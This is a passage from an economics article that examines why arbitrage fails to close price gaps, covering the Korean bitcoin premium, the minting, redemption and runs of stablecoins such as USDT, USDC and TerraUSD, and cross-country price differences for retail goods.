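| All of these and exchange-rate volatility together | 49% | 19% |

The first four rows overlap, so they do not add up to the last. Capital controls have no row because the daily regression contains no measure of them. Choi and colleagues infer their effect by comparing Korea with Europe, where money moves freely to and from the United States. In Europe the gap averaged 0.27 percent and never exceeded 4.4 percent in either direction. Fees, volatility and delays also had much smaller effects there, at most one-sixteenth as large when tested one at a time.

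Their explanation is that the controls make every other cost matter more, because a trader who can make only a few trips a year will not use one on a small gap. In their model, each trader can make only one trip and waits for the premium to rise well above the cost of the trade. Higher volatility lengthens the wait.

The link between fees and the premium looks too large for cost alone to explain. Each extra dollar in the average fee went with a premium about 0.7 percentage points higher, but a dollar is only 0.03 percent of even a $3,000 trade. Fees rise when many people use the blockchain at once, so they probably also reflect how frantic trading was.

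A comparison of 22 currency areas gives some support to capital controls as an explanation for the premiums. Premiums were about 2.2 percentage points smaller for each additional point on the economic freedom index that Choi and colleagues used. That estimate is only weakly significant, and several open economies don't fit the pattern. The average premium was 6.95 percent in New Zealand, 5.51 in Sweden and 3.88 in Britain, against 2.97 in Korea in the same data. Thin trading in some of these markets may partly explain the exceptions, but a bitcoin premium alone doesn't prove that a country has capital controls.

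### Gaps between countries, exchanges and coins

Makarov and Schoar studied individual trades on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Between December 2017 and early February 2018, the price of bitcoin in South Korea averaged more than 15 percent above the American price, and on several days it was 40 percent above. The average gap with the United States was about 10 percent for Japan and 3 percent for Europe. Between exchanges in the same country, the gap typically stayed below 1 percent. Exchanges within a country also differ in quality and in the risk of theft, so those differences are unlikely to explain the much larger gaps between countries.

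Comparing premiums across coins is a sharper test. Suppose ether, another cryptocurrency, carried a 5 percent premium in Korea while bitcoin carried 10 percent. A trader could send bitcoin in, swap it for ether on a Korean exchange and send the ether out, gaining almost 5 percent without handling won. Makarov and Schoar found that when the won price of bitcoin was more than 20 percent too high, the price of ether in bitcoin differed by only 3 percent on average between Korea and abroad. Choi and colleagues found that four coins had average premiums between 7.2 and 7.6 percent from October 2017 to April 2018, and these differences were too small to cover trading costs. A Korean trader cannot get around the controls by buying a different coin, because every coin carries about the same premium in won. Borri and Shakhnov reached a similar result in 2023, according to the survey *Corporate Finance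 in the Age of Fintech* (2025).

Makarov and Schoar found that the gaps opened in many countries at once when bitcoin was rising quickly and buying pressure was strong, and that they widened more in countries with larger average premiums. Because arbitrageurs cannot move unlimited money, extra Korean demand raises the Korean price instead of drawing in coins from abroad. When the price on one exchange rose above the others, its later returns tended to be lower, so the gaps did close, though slowly.

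Makarov and Schoar estimate that traders missed at least $2 billion of arbitrage profit across all regions between December 2017 and February 2018. They find this surprising, since industry reports suggest that large institutions can get around limits on moving money. Fear of losing funds on an unreliable exchange may have kept some institutions away. Crepelliere, Pelster and Zeisberger (2022) found that price gaps between exchanges later shrank until arbitrage no longer earned a meaningful return, and they connect this to more institutional trading.

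A competing explanation is that the premium is a local bubble. Eom argued in 2021 that it rises with trading volume and volatility, as bubbles in shares do. *Is the Kimchi premium a speculative bubble?* re-examines that evidence and finds that the relationship is not stable over time. Choi and colleagues found that higher volume went with a higher premium when they looked at volume alone, but with a lower premium after they controlled for fees and volatility. Speculation could still be the source of the demand, but the bubble explanation does not show why arbitrageurs failed to meet it.

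### Money that got out through the banks

Some traders did get their won out of Korea. Chinese owners of bitcoin, shut out of exchanges at home, could send coins to Korea, sell them at the premium and remit the proceeds through a bank. In April 2021, Park and Kim (2021) reported in *Chinese investors enjoy bitcoin arbitrage gains on Kimchi Premium* that yuan transfers from Korea's five major banks had reached $72.57 million in nine days, compared with $9.07 million in all of March.

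A study quoted in Digital Money Box's *Study Reveals South Korea's 'Kimchi Premium' Strongly Linked to International Remittances* found that the premium rose with remittances to China, even after controlling for shares, bonds, exchange rates and the wider economy. Most likely, a high premium attracts the remittances, since the coin sales that fund them should narrow it.

Traders who sent money abroad for arbitrage risked prosecution. Forkast reports that Seoul prosecutors examined more than 2 trillion won, about $1.5 billion, in transfers through Shinhan and Woori banks on suspicion of money laundering by crypto speculators. Much of the money went to China. This risk is one of the barriers that let the two prices differ, and it is greatest for traders who move enough money to affect the price.

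### Bitcoin prices as shadow exchange rates

If coins cross borders easily and money does not, a bitcoin's price in two currencies implies an exchange rate between them. If a bitcoin costs $10,000 abroad and 12.1 million won in South Korea, the implied rate is 1,210 won per dollar. If the official rate is 1,100, bitcoin trades at a 10 percent premium in South Korea.

*What Do Bitcoin Premiums Measure?* (Niu, 2024) calculates such shadow rates for 80 currencies from 2017 to 2023, using trades on a website where people exchanged bitcoin directly with one another. Premiums were larger where sending money abroad by ordinary means was harder, especially under tight capital controls and managed exchange rates. They also tended to come before a fall in the currency's official value. When exchange rates became more volatile, premiums widened while trading volume changed little, as one would expect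 if few people could bring in more coins.

These results concern a peer-to-peer market, so they don't carry over directly to the large Korean exchanges. Axis (2026) tries to apply the idea there in *The huge shock in the South Korean cryptocurrency market*, a trading commentary. It notes that a 40 percent premium in 2017, when the official rate was about 1,060 won per dollar, implied a rate near 1,480, which the won reached in December 2024. This is unconvincing because a match seven years later is hard to tell from a coincidence.

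### The supposed floor and the discount of 2026

Axis also claims that the premium has a floor of about 1.24 percent for as long as capital controls last. *Nonlinear dynamics of Kimchi premium* (Seo, Koo and Yang, 2024) estimates 1.24 percent as the long-run steady state of the bitcoin premium, not its minimum. The paper's model has a no-arbitrage band like Obstfeld and Taylor's, and the premium can drift below 1.24 percent, or below zero.

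The Korean price had already fallen below the American one during the boom that made the Korean premium famous, and was 4.5 percent lower at one point in Choi and colleagues' data for October 2017 to April 2018. The premium's later peaks were lower than in 2018. Forkast's *Kimchi Premium hits highest level since May* reported a premium of 7 percent in late November 2021, and The Block's *South Korea's bitcoin 'kimchi premium' soars to 10-month high* reported more than 13 percent for April 2024 and 8.24 percent shortly after a peak in early 2025.

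In 2026 the Korean price fell below the foreign one and stayed there. On June 5, Edaily's *한국서 비트코인 250만원 더 싸다…코스피에 밀린 코인 '역김치 프리미엄’* (2026) reported that bitcoin cost about 2.5 million won less in Korea, a discount of roughly 2.5 percent if the price was then near 100 million won. The article attributed the discount to a booming stock market and uncertainty about regulation. Lee (2026), in *Koreans lose interest in crypto trading*, describes an office worker who had planned to buy bitcoin in the next slump but hesitated because semiconductor shares were doing so well.

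The discount was still 1.35 percent on August 21, according to IT Times' *Bitcoin Records -1.35% Reverse Kimchi Premium in South Korea on August 21* (2026). The same day, The Block's *Upbit trading volume spikes 273% as South Korean investors re-enter crypto* (2026) reported a surge in trading on Upbit, the largest Korean exchange. The discount had ended by August 26, and Edaily's *환율 내리고, 투심 살아나니…'최장' 코인 역김치 프리미엄 해소* (2026) called it the longest on record. On September 1, bitcoin cost about 1 percent more on Upbit than on Binance, a large international exchange, according to UDN's *比特幣「辛奇溢價」重現預示續漲？*. The premium had lasted a week, its longest run since early May.

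A discount that lasts for months while the controls remain in force rules out a permanent floor. It is less of a problem for Seo and colleagues' model, because Choi and colleagues estimate that exchanges charge 0.5 to 2 percent for trading, so a gap of 1.35 percent may not cover the cost of arbitrage. But the model's steady state, estimated from earlier years, may not describe a market that local buyers have left.

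The controls help explain why discounts have been much smaller than premiums. To profit from a discount, a trader buys the coin in Korea, sells it abroad and brings the dollars back, which is easier than taking money out. In June 2026, Korea's five largest won exchanges sent 2.76 trillion won in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar, to foreign exchanges and received 2.20 trillion back, according to official figures in Frances (2026), in *Korea Crypto News*. But few traders can arbitrage the gap, because foreigners cannot easily open Korean accounts and, as CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin's Korea Premium Flips Positive After Its Longest Losing Streak* notes, Korean companies cannot open them to buy bitcoin. The American exchange Coinbase also had a record run of discounts that summer, and Asianet Newsable's *Coinbase Bitcoin Premium Stuck In Negative Territory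 For 48 Days* (2026) put the gap at only 0.09 percent.

Edaily attributes the end of the Korean discount to recovering demand and a cheaper dollar. The exchange rate affects the premium because the premium compares prices in two currencies. If the dollar falls 1 percent against the won and neither bitcoin price changes, the premium rises by about 1 point. *Economic policy uncertainty and the Kimchi premium* finds that when uncertainty about Korean economic policy rises, bitcoin gets more expensive in Korea and the dollar strengthens against the won, which push the premium in opposite directions.

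### Two shocks that began on Korean exchanges

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. Axis reports that bitcoin fell about 30 percent on Korean exchanges and about 2 percent worldwide, so at most about a fifteenth of the Korean fall spread to other markets. The exchanges' websites crashed and potential buyers could not log in, while traders connected by software could still place orders. The gap closed within hours. Ramirez, in *Where in the World is Crypto Trading?*, instead describes a premium during the same crisis, with bitcoin at almost $115,000. Both accounts could be right if the Korean price overshot as it recovered, but they do not establish the order of events.

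The other shock came at around 19:00 on February 6, 2026, when Bithumb, the second-largest Korean exchange, accidentally credited customers with bitcoins, according to *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026), a statement from the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator. Axis puts the amount at 620,000 coins, almost 3 percent of all the bitcoins that can ever exist, and says the price in won fell 17 percent before rebounding.

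An exchange records trades between its customers in its own books, and the blockchain changes only when someone withdraws coins. Customers could therefore sell the mistaken credits on Bithumb at once, but they had to withdraw real bitcoins before selling anywhere else. Buyers who got coins at 17 percent off also had to withdraw them before they could resell them at full price on another exchange. This would have confined the fall to Bithumb for as long as withdrawals were slower than sales. Axis gives no prices for Upbit or foreign exchanges that evening, so its account shows that the won price fell on Bithumb but not whether any of the fall spread.

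## Issuance and redemption records of stablecoins

Traders who sold bitcoin in South Korea got won that they could not freely turn back into dollars. The largest stablecoins can be turned back into dollars through their issuers. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, sell new tokens to approved traders for $1 each and buy them back at the same price. Everyone else trades existing tokens on exchanges, where the price moves with supply and demand. Because public blockchains record every token issuers create or destroy, researchers can count the traders who connect the issuers with the exchanges.

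### The trade and its costs

When USDT sells for $0.99 on an exchange, an approved trader can buy tokens there and redeem them with Tether for $1 each, which takes them out of circulation. When it sells for $1.01, the trader can make the opposite conversion trade by paying Tether $1 to create, or mint, a new token and selling it on the exchange.

Fees account for much of the width of the no-arbitrage band. *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* (Ma, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) reports that Tether sets a minimum transaction of $100,000 and charges the greater of $1,000 or 0.1 percent per redemption. The table shows how these terms affect a trader who buys at $0.99, excluding exchange fees.

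| Tokens redeemed | Redemption fee | Profit at a price of $0.99 | Price at which the trade breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0.990 |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $0.999 |
| 10,000,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0.999 |

The lower edge of the band is therefore about $0.999 for trades in the millions and $0.99 for the smallest permitted trade. Minting costs less than redeeming, so the upper edge is closer to $1.

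Tokens move at any time of day, but dollars move only when banks are open, which adds delay. A trader who buys tokens on Friday night and gets paid on Monday loses only about 0.04 percent in interest at 5 percent a year. Doubt about the payment matters more, since a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of the money costs the trader 0.1 percent on average, as much as Tether's fee.

Exchanges can also make it slow or expensive to get dollars out. *What keeps stablecoins stable?* (Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj, 2023) notes that the exchange Bitfinex quoted 7 to 15 days for dollar withdrawals and charged 3 percent to customers who withdrew more than twice a month or took out more than $1 million. A trader who minted at $1, sold on Bitfinex at $1.01 and paid that charge would have lost about 2 cents per token.

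According to Ma and colleagues, Circle lets businesses in general register as approved traders, while Tether requires a long background check and restricts where traders can be based. Someone without approval can't redeem USDT with Tether, so buying it at $0.99 is only a convergence trade, a bet that the market price will return to $1.

### Wider access to Tether in 2019

In April 2019 Tether started to move USDT from a blockchain called Omni to Ethereum, which had more users and processed payments more efficiently. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj used the move as a natural experiment. On an average day, 1.4 addresses traded with Tether's treasury on Omni, compared with 4.0 on Ethereum. After the move, the average gap between the USDT price and $1 fell by about half, and the half-life of a gap fell from six days to three. Some of the faster closing of gaps may reflect a narrower band instead of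 faster trading.

Relative to stablecoins that had not changed blockchains, USDT's price gaps shrank by about a third, so part of the halving was probably common to all stablecoins. The timing supports attributing the rest to USDT's move from Omni to Ethereum. The improvement was largest in the last quarter of 2019, and by October of that year Tether was creating more USDT on Ethereum than on Omni. After the move, traders also made smaller deposits and earned less per trade, as one would expect with more competition. In an earlier version of the study, Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj estimated that arbitrage spreads had fallen from 70 to 30 basis points (0.7 to 0.3 percent).

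The evidence for arbitrage is stronger for minting than for redemption. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj compared each deposit at Tether with the market price at that time, subtracted trading costs, and found that minting was profitable on average. Redemptions responded less to price, partly because they cost more and many holders redeem for other reasons, such as needing cash or moving tokens to another blockchain.

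### Six redeemers and 521

Ma and colleagues compared the six largest stablecoins backed by dollar assets. The table gives their Ethereum figures for the two biggest.

| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Traders redeeming in an average month | 6 | 521 |
| Share of redemptions by the largest trader | 66% | 45% |
| Redemptions in an average month | $577 million | $2,976 million |
| Median discount when the price is below $1 | 0.11% | under 0.01% |
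| Average discount | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Price gap that goes with redeeming or creating 10% of all tokens | 2.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

USDT's median discount is almost exactly its 0.1 percent redemption fee, as one would expect if traders usually narrowed the discount only until it equaled the fee. The average discount is much larger because of a few days with very large discounts.

Among the six coins, those with fewer arbitrageurs had larger price gaps. But six coins are a small sample, and they also differ in other ways. Tether's reserves were less liquid than Circle's, for example, and buyers may have marked USDT down because of that. The 2019 comparison is better evidence that access matters, because it follows one coin before and after a change.

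The last row of the table also suggests that the number of redeemers has a limited effect. USDC had almost 90 times as many redeemers as USDT, but a redemption wave of the same relative size moved its price only about a quarter less. That fits the earlier result that most of the narrowing in the price gap comes from the first few rivals to a lone trader. Many of the 521 USDC redeemers may also have been businesses cashing out rather than traders looking for price gaps.

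The evidence that the band has narrowed comes mostly from these earlier years. Ma and colleagues find smaller discounts when they start the comparison in January 2020 instead of including each coin's earliest days, but their study compares coins with one another and does not track the band year by year. *Who Restores the Peg?* (2026) simulates how fast prices recover after moving away from $1. When the cost of minting and redeeming is low, the half-life of a gap stays at two to four steps, almost regardless of conditions on the exchanges. The half-life rises sharply once that cost passes a critical level. The model's costs and steps do not translate into actual fees or days, but the results suggest that a stablecoin's recovery can suddenly get worse as redemption becomes harder.

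### Why more redeemers can make a run easier

Ma and colleagues argue that issuers limit how many redeemers they approve, even if more would keep the price closer to $1, because cheap and easy selling makes a run more likely.

Issuers invest some of their reserves in assets that they can only sell quickly at a loss. Suppose selling in a hurry loses 5 percent. To pay out $1, the issuer has to sell assets worth about $1.05, and the tokens that remain have less behind them. If a fraction λ of holders sell and φ is the loss on a quick sale, the value left per remaining token is

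(1 − φ − λ) / ((1 − φ)(1 − λ)).

Sellers get less than $1 because arbitrageurs buy at a discount to cover their costs. Arbitrageurs pay 1 − Kλ, where K is smaller when there are more arbitrageurs or each has more capacity. The table uses φ = 0.05 and compares K = 0.2, close to the estimate for USDT, with K = 0.02.

| Holders who sell | Price for sellers, K = 0.2 | Price for sellers, K = 0.02 | Value left for those who stay |
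|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.960 | $0.996 | $0.987 |
| 50% | $0.900 | $0.990 | $0.947 |
| 80% | $0.840 | $0.984 | $0.789 |

When arbitrage is weak, selling is better than holding only if about three-quarters of holders sell, but when it is strong, selling is better however few others sell. The example leaves out the benefit of continuing to use the token, which gives holders a reason to stay, and the chance that the reserves fail altogether, which gives them a reason to sell.

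Issuers with hard-to-sell reserves should then approve fewer redeemers, which matches Tether's choice. The number of redeemers therefore doesn't fully explain the link between few redeemers and large discounts.

Ma and colleagues estimate the risk of a run by fitting their model to reserve reports, market prices and lending rates. For September 2021, they find a run probability of about 2.5 percent for USDT and 2.1 percent for USDC. USDC's reserves were all bank deposits then, but the deposits were mostly uninsured and Circle had many redeemers. In the model, a 0.5 percent redemption fee removes most of the risk for both coins. These estimates depend on the model and on reserve figures that the issuers reported themselves.

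Uday Rajan's objection in *Discussion of Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj* (2022) concerns the arbitrageurs rather than the holders. He accepts that the arrangement should work in normal conditions but warns that liquidity tends to vanish when markets are under stress. In three later or contemporary failures, the trade broke down at a different step each time.

### USDC: no dollar until Monday

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. Circle disclosed that about $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves was still at the bank. The exchange Coinbase stopped converting USDC into dollars for the weekend, and Circle could not make ordinary bank payments until Monday. On Saturday, USDC's price fell to about $0.88.

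If Circle had lost the whole deposit, the remaining reserves would still have been worth about $0.92 per token. A buyer at $0.88 would still have made a profit if the other banks holding Circle's money survived and Circle kept redeeming, but nobody could be sure of either. Traders could buy the token that weekend but could not redeem it for dollars, so the usual conversion trade depended on what would happen on Monday.

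On Sunday evening the US authorities announced that they would protect all the bank's depositors. The price was back near $1 on Monday. The end of the doubt about the reserves and the reopening of the banks both contributed to the recovery, but they happened too close together to separate their effects.

The fall also spread to DAI, a stablecoin that holders can obtain by locking up other cryptocurrencies. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj describe a program, introduced in December 2020, that swaps USDC for DAI one for one. The program had been a remedy for DAI's persistent price gaps, but in March 2023 it let holders of falling USDC swap into DAI at par, and DAI dropped well below $1 too.

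### TerraUSD: a dollar's worth of a falling token

TerraUSD had no dollar reserves that holders could claim, and its price depended on a second token, Luna. *A Classification Framework for Stablecoin Designs* (2019) describes the general design, in which the second token absorbs the volatility of the first. In Terra's version, anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, or exchange $1 worth of Luna for one new TerraUSD. When TerraUSD traded at $0.99, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 worth of Luna and sell the Luna.

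The trade works only if the trader can sell the Luna for about $1, and each redemption adds to the supply of Luna. At the start of May 2022 there were about 18 billion TerraUSD and 350 million Luna, and Luna cost about $80. At that price, redeeming every TerraUSD would have created 225 million Luna, increasing the supply by about two-thirds. At a Luna price of $1, it would have created 18 billion, more than 50 times the original supply. Luna's owners therefore had reason to sell as soon as redemptions picked up, and their selling lowered the price, so each later redemption created even more Luna.

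TerraUSD lost its peg on May 9. A foundation linked to the project spent almost all of its reserve of about 80,000 bitcoins trying to support the price. By May 13, Luna had fallen to a fraction of a cent, its supply had passed 6 trillion, and TerraUSD was below $0.20. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj conclude that TerraUSD had no clear arbitrage mechanism to restore its price when it traded at a discount. The swap did exist on paper, and it didn't require an open bank or a list of approved traders. But Terra lacked an asset that would hold its value while people redeemed, and more redeemers would have created Luna faster.

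### USDe: a gap on one exchange

The company Ethena backs its token USDe with cryptocurrencies and with short futures positions that offset changes in their prices. On October 10, 2025, during a sharp fall in crypto markets, USDe dropped to about $0.65 on Binance. It stayed much closer to $1 on other large trading venues, and Ethena said that minting and redemption had continued without interruption.

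The obvious trade was to buy USDe on Binance, withdraw it, and redeem it or sell it elsewhere. Guy Young, Ethena's founder, said that problems with deposits and withdrawals at Binance had kept market makers from completing this trade. Ethena had an interest in blaming the exchange, but the difference in prices between venues supports his account, because doubt about USDe's backing would have lowered the price everywhere.

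Binance's rules made the fall worse. Many customers had borrowed against USDe, and Binance valued this collateral at the price on its own exchange. As that price fell, Binance forced customers to close positions, including some whose collateral was worth far more elsewhere. Binance later paid affected users about $283 million, a figure that also covered two other tokens, and said it would consider redemption prices when valuing collateral.

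### Redemption rules in late 2026

The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 set the first federal rules for payment stablecoins. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its final rule under the act on October 21, 2026, effective January 18, 2027. Other agencies' rules mostly remain proposals, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

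Issuers must generally redeem stablecoins within two business days. According to Jones Day's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework Under The GENIUS Act* (2026), this period starts only once the issuer has received the order and completed its checks on the customer, and it ends when the issuer sends the payment. A holder who bought tokens on an exchange and has never dealt with the issuer may therefore wait longer. The OCC's earlier proposal would also have required issuers to publish their minimum redemption size, according to Dechert's *GENIUS Act*. That requirement implies that issuers could continue to set minimums.

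The same proposal would have automatically extended the deadline to seven days if requests exceeded 10 percent of outstanding tokens within 24 hours. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports that commenters thought this could add to market stress. In Ma and colleagues' framework, the delay would limit arbitrage, lowering the run risk but widening the discount. However, holders who saw requests nearing 10 percent might have rushed to redeem before the extension took effect, and Ma and colleagues' main model does not include this effect. Under the final rule, the issuer must notify the OCC and request any extension.

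The OCC also requires reserves to cover all outstanding tokens at all times. At least 5 percent must be immediately available and, with some exceptions, no more than 40 percent can be held at any one counterparty. Circle's deposit at Silicon Valley Bank was about 8 percent of its reserves, so the 40 percent limit alone would have allowed it, and a redemption deadline counted in business days would not have gotten holders their dollars that weekend. The act would have ruled out TerraUSD's design much more clearly, because it limits reserves to assets such as cash, deposits and short-term government debt.

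The European Union gives holders a broader right. Any holder of a token tied to a single official currency can redeem it "at any time and at par value", normally without a fee, under a 2023 regulation on crypto-asset markets whose stablecoin provisions have applied since June 2024. Ma and colleagues' model implies that opening redemption to everyone would keep the price closer to €1 or $1 but make a run more likely unless reserves are liquid enough. EU law also requires issuers to keep at least 30 percent of reserves in bank deposits, the type of asset that caused USDC's trouble in 2023.

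Both systems ban issuers from paying interest to holders. In Ma and colleagues' calibration, paying holders 4 percent would lower the probability of a run by 1.3 percentage points for USDC and 0.8 for USDT, because holders would have more to lose by selling.

Neither redemption rule would have closed the USDe gap. Both rules cover what an issuer owes to holders, but the traders on Binance needed to get their tokens off the exchange.

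## Price surveys of goods sold in different countries

Price gaps on ordinary goods are much wider than on stablecoins and can last for years. A stablecoin's issuer promises to pay $1 for each token, so everyone knows what the price should be, but nobody makes such a promise for a carton of rice or a pair of boots. People mostly buy these goods to use them, and few shoppers could resell them abroad. The gaps are also harder to measure, because a researcher must first make sure that the goods on sale in two countries are the same.

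### Matching goods

In *Understanding European Real Exchange Rates*, Crucini, Telmer and Zachariadis (2005) used retail price surveys by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Eurostat ran the surveys in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990, mostly in capital cities, and expanded them from 658 items in nine countries to 1,896 items in 13. Eurostat described each item narrowly, for example as a 500-gram carton of long-grain rice or a dishwasher of a selected brand. Crucini and colleagues dropped items that too few countries reported and prices that differed from the median by a factor of five or more, which left 3,545 of the 5,449 items in the four surveys.

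Converted into Belgian francs, the 1985 price of the rice ranged from 26 to 52 francs, and that of a month's television rental from 1,191 to 3,136. A six-kilometer bus ride cost 9 francs in Greece and 58 in France.

Most other studies have relied on price indexes, which set the cost of a group of goods at 100 in a base year and record later changes. If boots cost $100 in one country and $150 in another, both indexes start at 100. If both prices then rise by 10 percent, both indexes reach 110, and neither shows the $55 gap. Researchers can use indexes to measure how much relative prices change, but not how far apart prices are in different countries.

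Averages over many goods also mislead because high and low prices cancel out. After allowing for differences in income and value-added tax, Crucini and colleagues found that roughly as many goods were overpriced as underpriced between any two EU countries. A country's average price level differed from the European average by more than 10 percent in only four of 47 cases. Prices of individual goods varied much more, with an average dispersion of 28 percent. Dispersion here is roughly the typical distance of one country's price from the European average for that good.

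### Local costs

Even a good that crosses borders easily reaches the customer through a local shop with local rent and wages. Crucini and colleagues describe the retail price as

price = W^α × T^(1−α),

where W is the cost of inputs that nobody can trade across borders, such as labor, T is the cost of inputs that traders can ship, and α is the share of the local inputs. Suppose that W is 50 percent higher in one city than in another and T is the same in both. A good with a local share of 0.2 then costs about 8 percent more in the expensive city, and one with a local share of 0.8 costs about 38 percent more. Traders could have removed every gap in shipped inputs, and the shop prices would still differ.

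The surveys fit this pattern. Price dispersion averaged 25 percent for traded goods and 40 percent for non-traded ones. It was 25 percent for goods that needed a below-average share of local inputs and 32 percent for the rest. A regression on both characteristics predicts 12 percent for the most traded good with the smallest share of local inputs, and 43 percent for a non-traded good with the largest. Most of the explained difference comes from the share of local inputs rather than from whether the final good can be traded. But the data rejected the exact formula, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

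### The border between the United States and Canada

Local costs also differ within countries, so they cannot show how much a national border adds to price differences. Engel and Rogers (1996), in *How Wide Is the Border?*, compared pairs of cities on the same side of the US-Canadian border with pairs on opposite sides, using price indexes for 14 categories of consumer goods in 14 American and nine Canadian cities. Of the 253 pairs, 126 crossed the border.

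Because indexes do not reveal price gaps, Engel and Rogers measured volatility, the standard deviation of two-month changes in one city's price relative to the other's in a common currency. A wider no-arbitrage band lets a relative price wander further, so a barrier to trade should raise its volatility. Leaving out the terms for individual cities and goods, their equation is

volatility = constant + β₁ × ln(distance) + β₂ × border,

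where border is 1 for cities in different countries and 0 otherwise. Crossing the border adds as much volatility as multiplying the distance by exp(β₂/β₁).

The published estimate of the border effect was equivalent to 75,000 miles. In an earlier version of the paper, Engel and Rogers (1995) put their most conservative measure at 2,500 miles. They found that shops' slowness to change prices explained some of the effect but probably not most of it.

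Gorodnichenko and Tesar (2005), in *A Re-Examination of the Border Effect*, repeated the calculation with the same data and got β₁ = 1.076 and β₂ = 12.026, which gives about 71,400. They then pointed out that the comparison is flawed because average volatility was 0.031 for pairs of American cities and only 0.016 for pairs of Canadian ones. If cross-border pairs also had a volatility of 0.031, crossing the border would add nothing relative to American pairs. The equation would still attribute 0.0075 to the border, because it compares cross-border pairs with the average of the two domestic groups, 0.0235.

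When Gorodnichenko and Tesar allowed Canadian pairs to have their own level, β₂ fell to 4.148 and the border's equivalent distance fell from 71,438 kilometers to 47. The published version, *Border Effect or Country Effect?* (2009), concludes that the difference between the two countries' internal price distributions accounts for the entire effect that Engel and Rogers found.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The quantity exp(β₂/β₁) is a multiple of distance and has no unit, so "47 kilometers" is correct only for cities one kilometer apart. Two cities 500 kilometers apart would behave as if they were 23,500 kilometers apart. The coefficient itself fell by about two-thirds and was still statistically significant. Taking the exponential makes this moderate fall look much larger, just as it had made a moderate border effect look enormous.

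Exchange rates also complicate the comparison. When the Canadian dollar falls, nearly everything in Canadian shops becomes cheaper in American dollars at once, which makes relative prices more volatile only between cities on opposite sides of the border. Gorodnichenko and Tesar also studied the United States and Japan, where an earlier estimate had put the width of the border at 43,000 trillion miles. After they removed the effect of exchange-rate movements, price gaps between American and Japanese cities closed about as fast as gaps between American cities. Whether to remove that effect depends on the question, since a separate currency is part of what makes a border matter. Chahrour and Stevens argue that even structural models cannot distinguish a barrier at the border from segmentation inside each country, because data on prices and trade between countries are consistent with either.

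Comparing actual prices on either side of the border avoids some of these problems. Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Border Effect*, compared identical products, matched by barcode, in a single retailer's American and Canadian stores. Prices jumped by as much as 21 percent at the national border and by almost nothing at borders between states or provinces. The jump came almost entirely from wholesale costs and moved almost one for one with the exchange rate. Between June 2004 and June 2007, the median product went from about 5 percent cheaper in Canada to 15 percent more expensive. Gopinath and colleagues treat their price gaps as a lower bound on the cost of crossing the border, because prices can differ by less than that cost.

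### One seller, many countries

Online shops let researchers match far more products. Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon (2014), in *Currency Unions, Product Introductions, and the Real Exchange Rate*, collected daily online prices from Apple, IKEA, H&M and Zara for tens of thousands of products in dozens of countries. Countries that shared a currency often had exactly the same price for the same product. Outside currency unions the gaps were large, even where a government kept its exchange rate fixed, so the currency swings that complicated the Canadian comparison cannot fully explain price gaps between countries.

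Slow repricing cannot be the whole reason either. New products have no old price to correct, yet Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon found that their relative prices at introduction moved largely in step with the exchange rate.

The equal prices within currency unions are weak evidence of arbitrage, because each retailer sets its own price in every country. A retailer may charge the same price across the union because customers can easily compare prices in the same currency and would resent paying more than their neighbors. It may also do so because traders would otherwise buy where the price is lower and resell where it is higher, but price data alone are not enough to tell whether this is the case.

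A seller that can keep its markets apart has a reason to charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. In the standard model, a seller whose product costs $10 to supply charges $10 × e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. The best price is therefore $12.50 in a market where e is 5 and $20 in a market where e is 2. If shipping costs $1, a trader could buy at $12.50 and resell at $20 for a profit of $6.50, and enough such traders would make the two prices nearly equal.

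The seller can prevent this by limiting how many units each customer may buy, refusing to honor a warranty abroad, supplying each country through an exclusive distributor or banning resale in its contracts. Each of these raises the wedge without raising transport costs. The remaining shoppers buy for themselves, and saving $6.50 on one item rarely justifies a trip. The retailer that Gopinath and colleagues studied had similar markups in both countries, so if anyone set prices by country there, it was more likely the suppliers.

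### How long price gaps last

The real exchange rate is the ratio of two countries' price levels in a common currency. It would equal one if the same basket of goods cost the same everywhere, a condition economists call purchasing power parity. Real exchange rates swing widely from month to month and return slowly toward parity. *The Purchasing Power Parity Puzzle* (Rogoff, 1996) summarizes estimates of the half-life, the time it takes for half of a gap to close, as three to five years. At a half-life of four years, a 20 percent gap shrinks by only about 0.3 percentage points in the first month. Swings that large probably begin in currency markets and should fade once shops have had time to change their prices, which does not usually take years.

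One proposed answer is that averaging over goods makes price gaps seem to close more slowly than they do. Imbs, Mumtaz and colleagues argue in *PPP Strikes Back* (2005) that the gaps for different goods close at different speeds and that standard methods do not allow for this. Suppose a basket holds equal parts of two goods whose price gaps have half-lives of three months and 36 months, and each gap receives its own random shocks of the same average size. Shocks build up in the slow gap because they fade more slowly, so it has about ten times the variance of the fast one and accounts for most of the movement in the average. A model with one speed, fitted to the average gap, would find a half-life of about 19 months. With separate speeds, Imbs and colleagues found a half-life that may be as low as 11 months for real exchange rates in Europe.

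*Aggregation is not the solution*, a reply to Imbs and colleagues, argues that their measure is biased downward because it uses the wrong definition of the average response to a shock. The two-good basket shows how this can happen. Each month, one gap keeps about 0.794 of its size and the other about 0.981. A single good with the average fraction, 0.887, would have a half-life of 5.8 months, but if both gaps start at the same size, their average takes 8.3 months to halve. After correcting for the bias, the reply gets the standard slow estimates again. Goods do adjust at different speeds, but that alone may not solve the puzzle.

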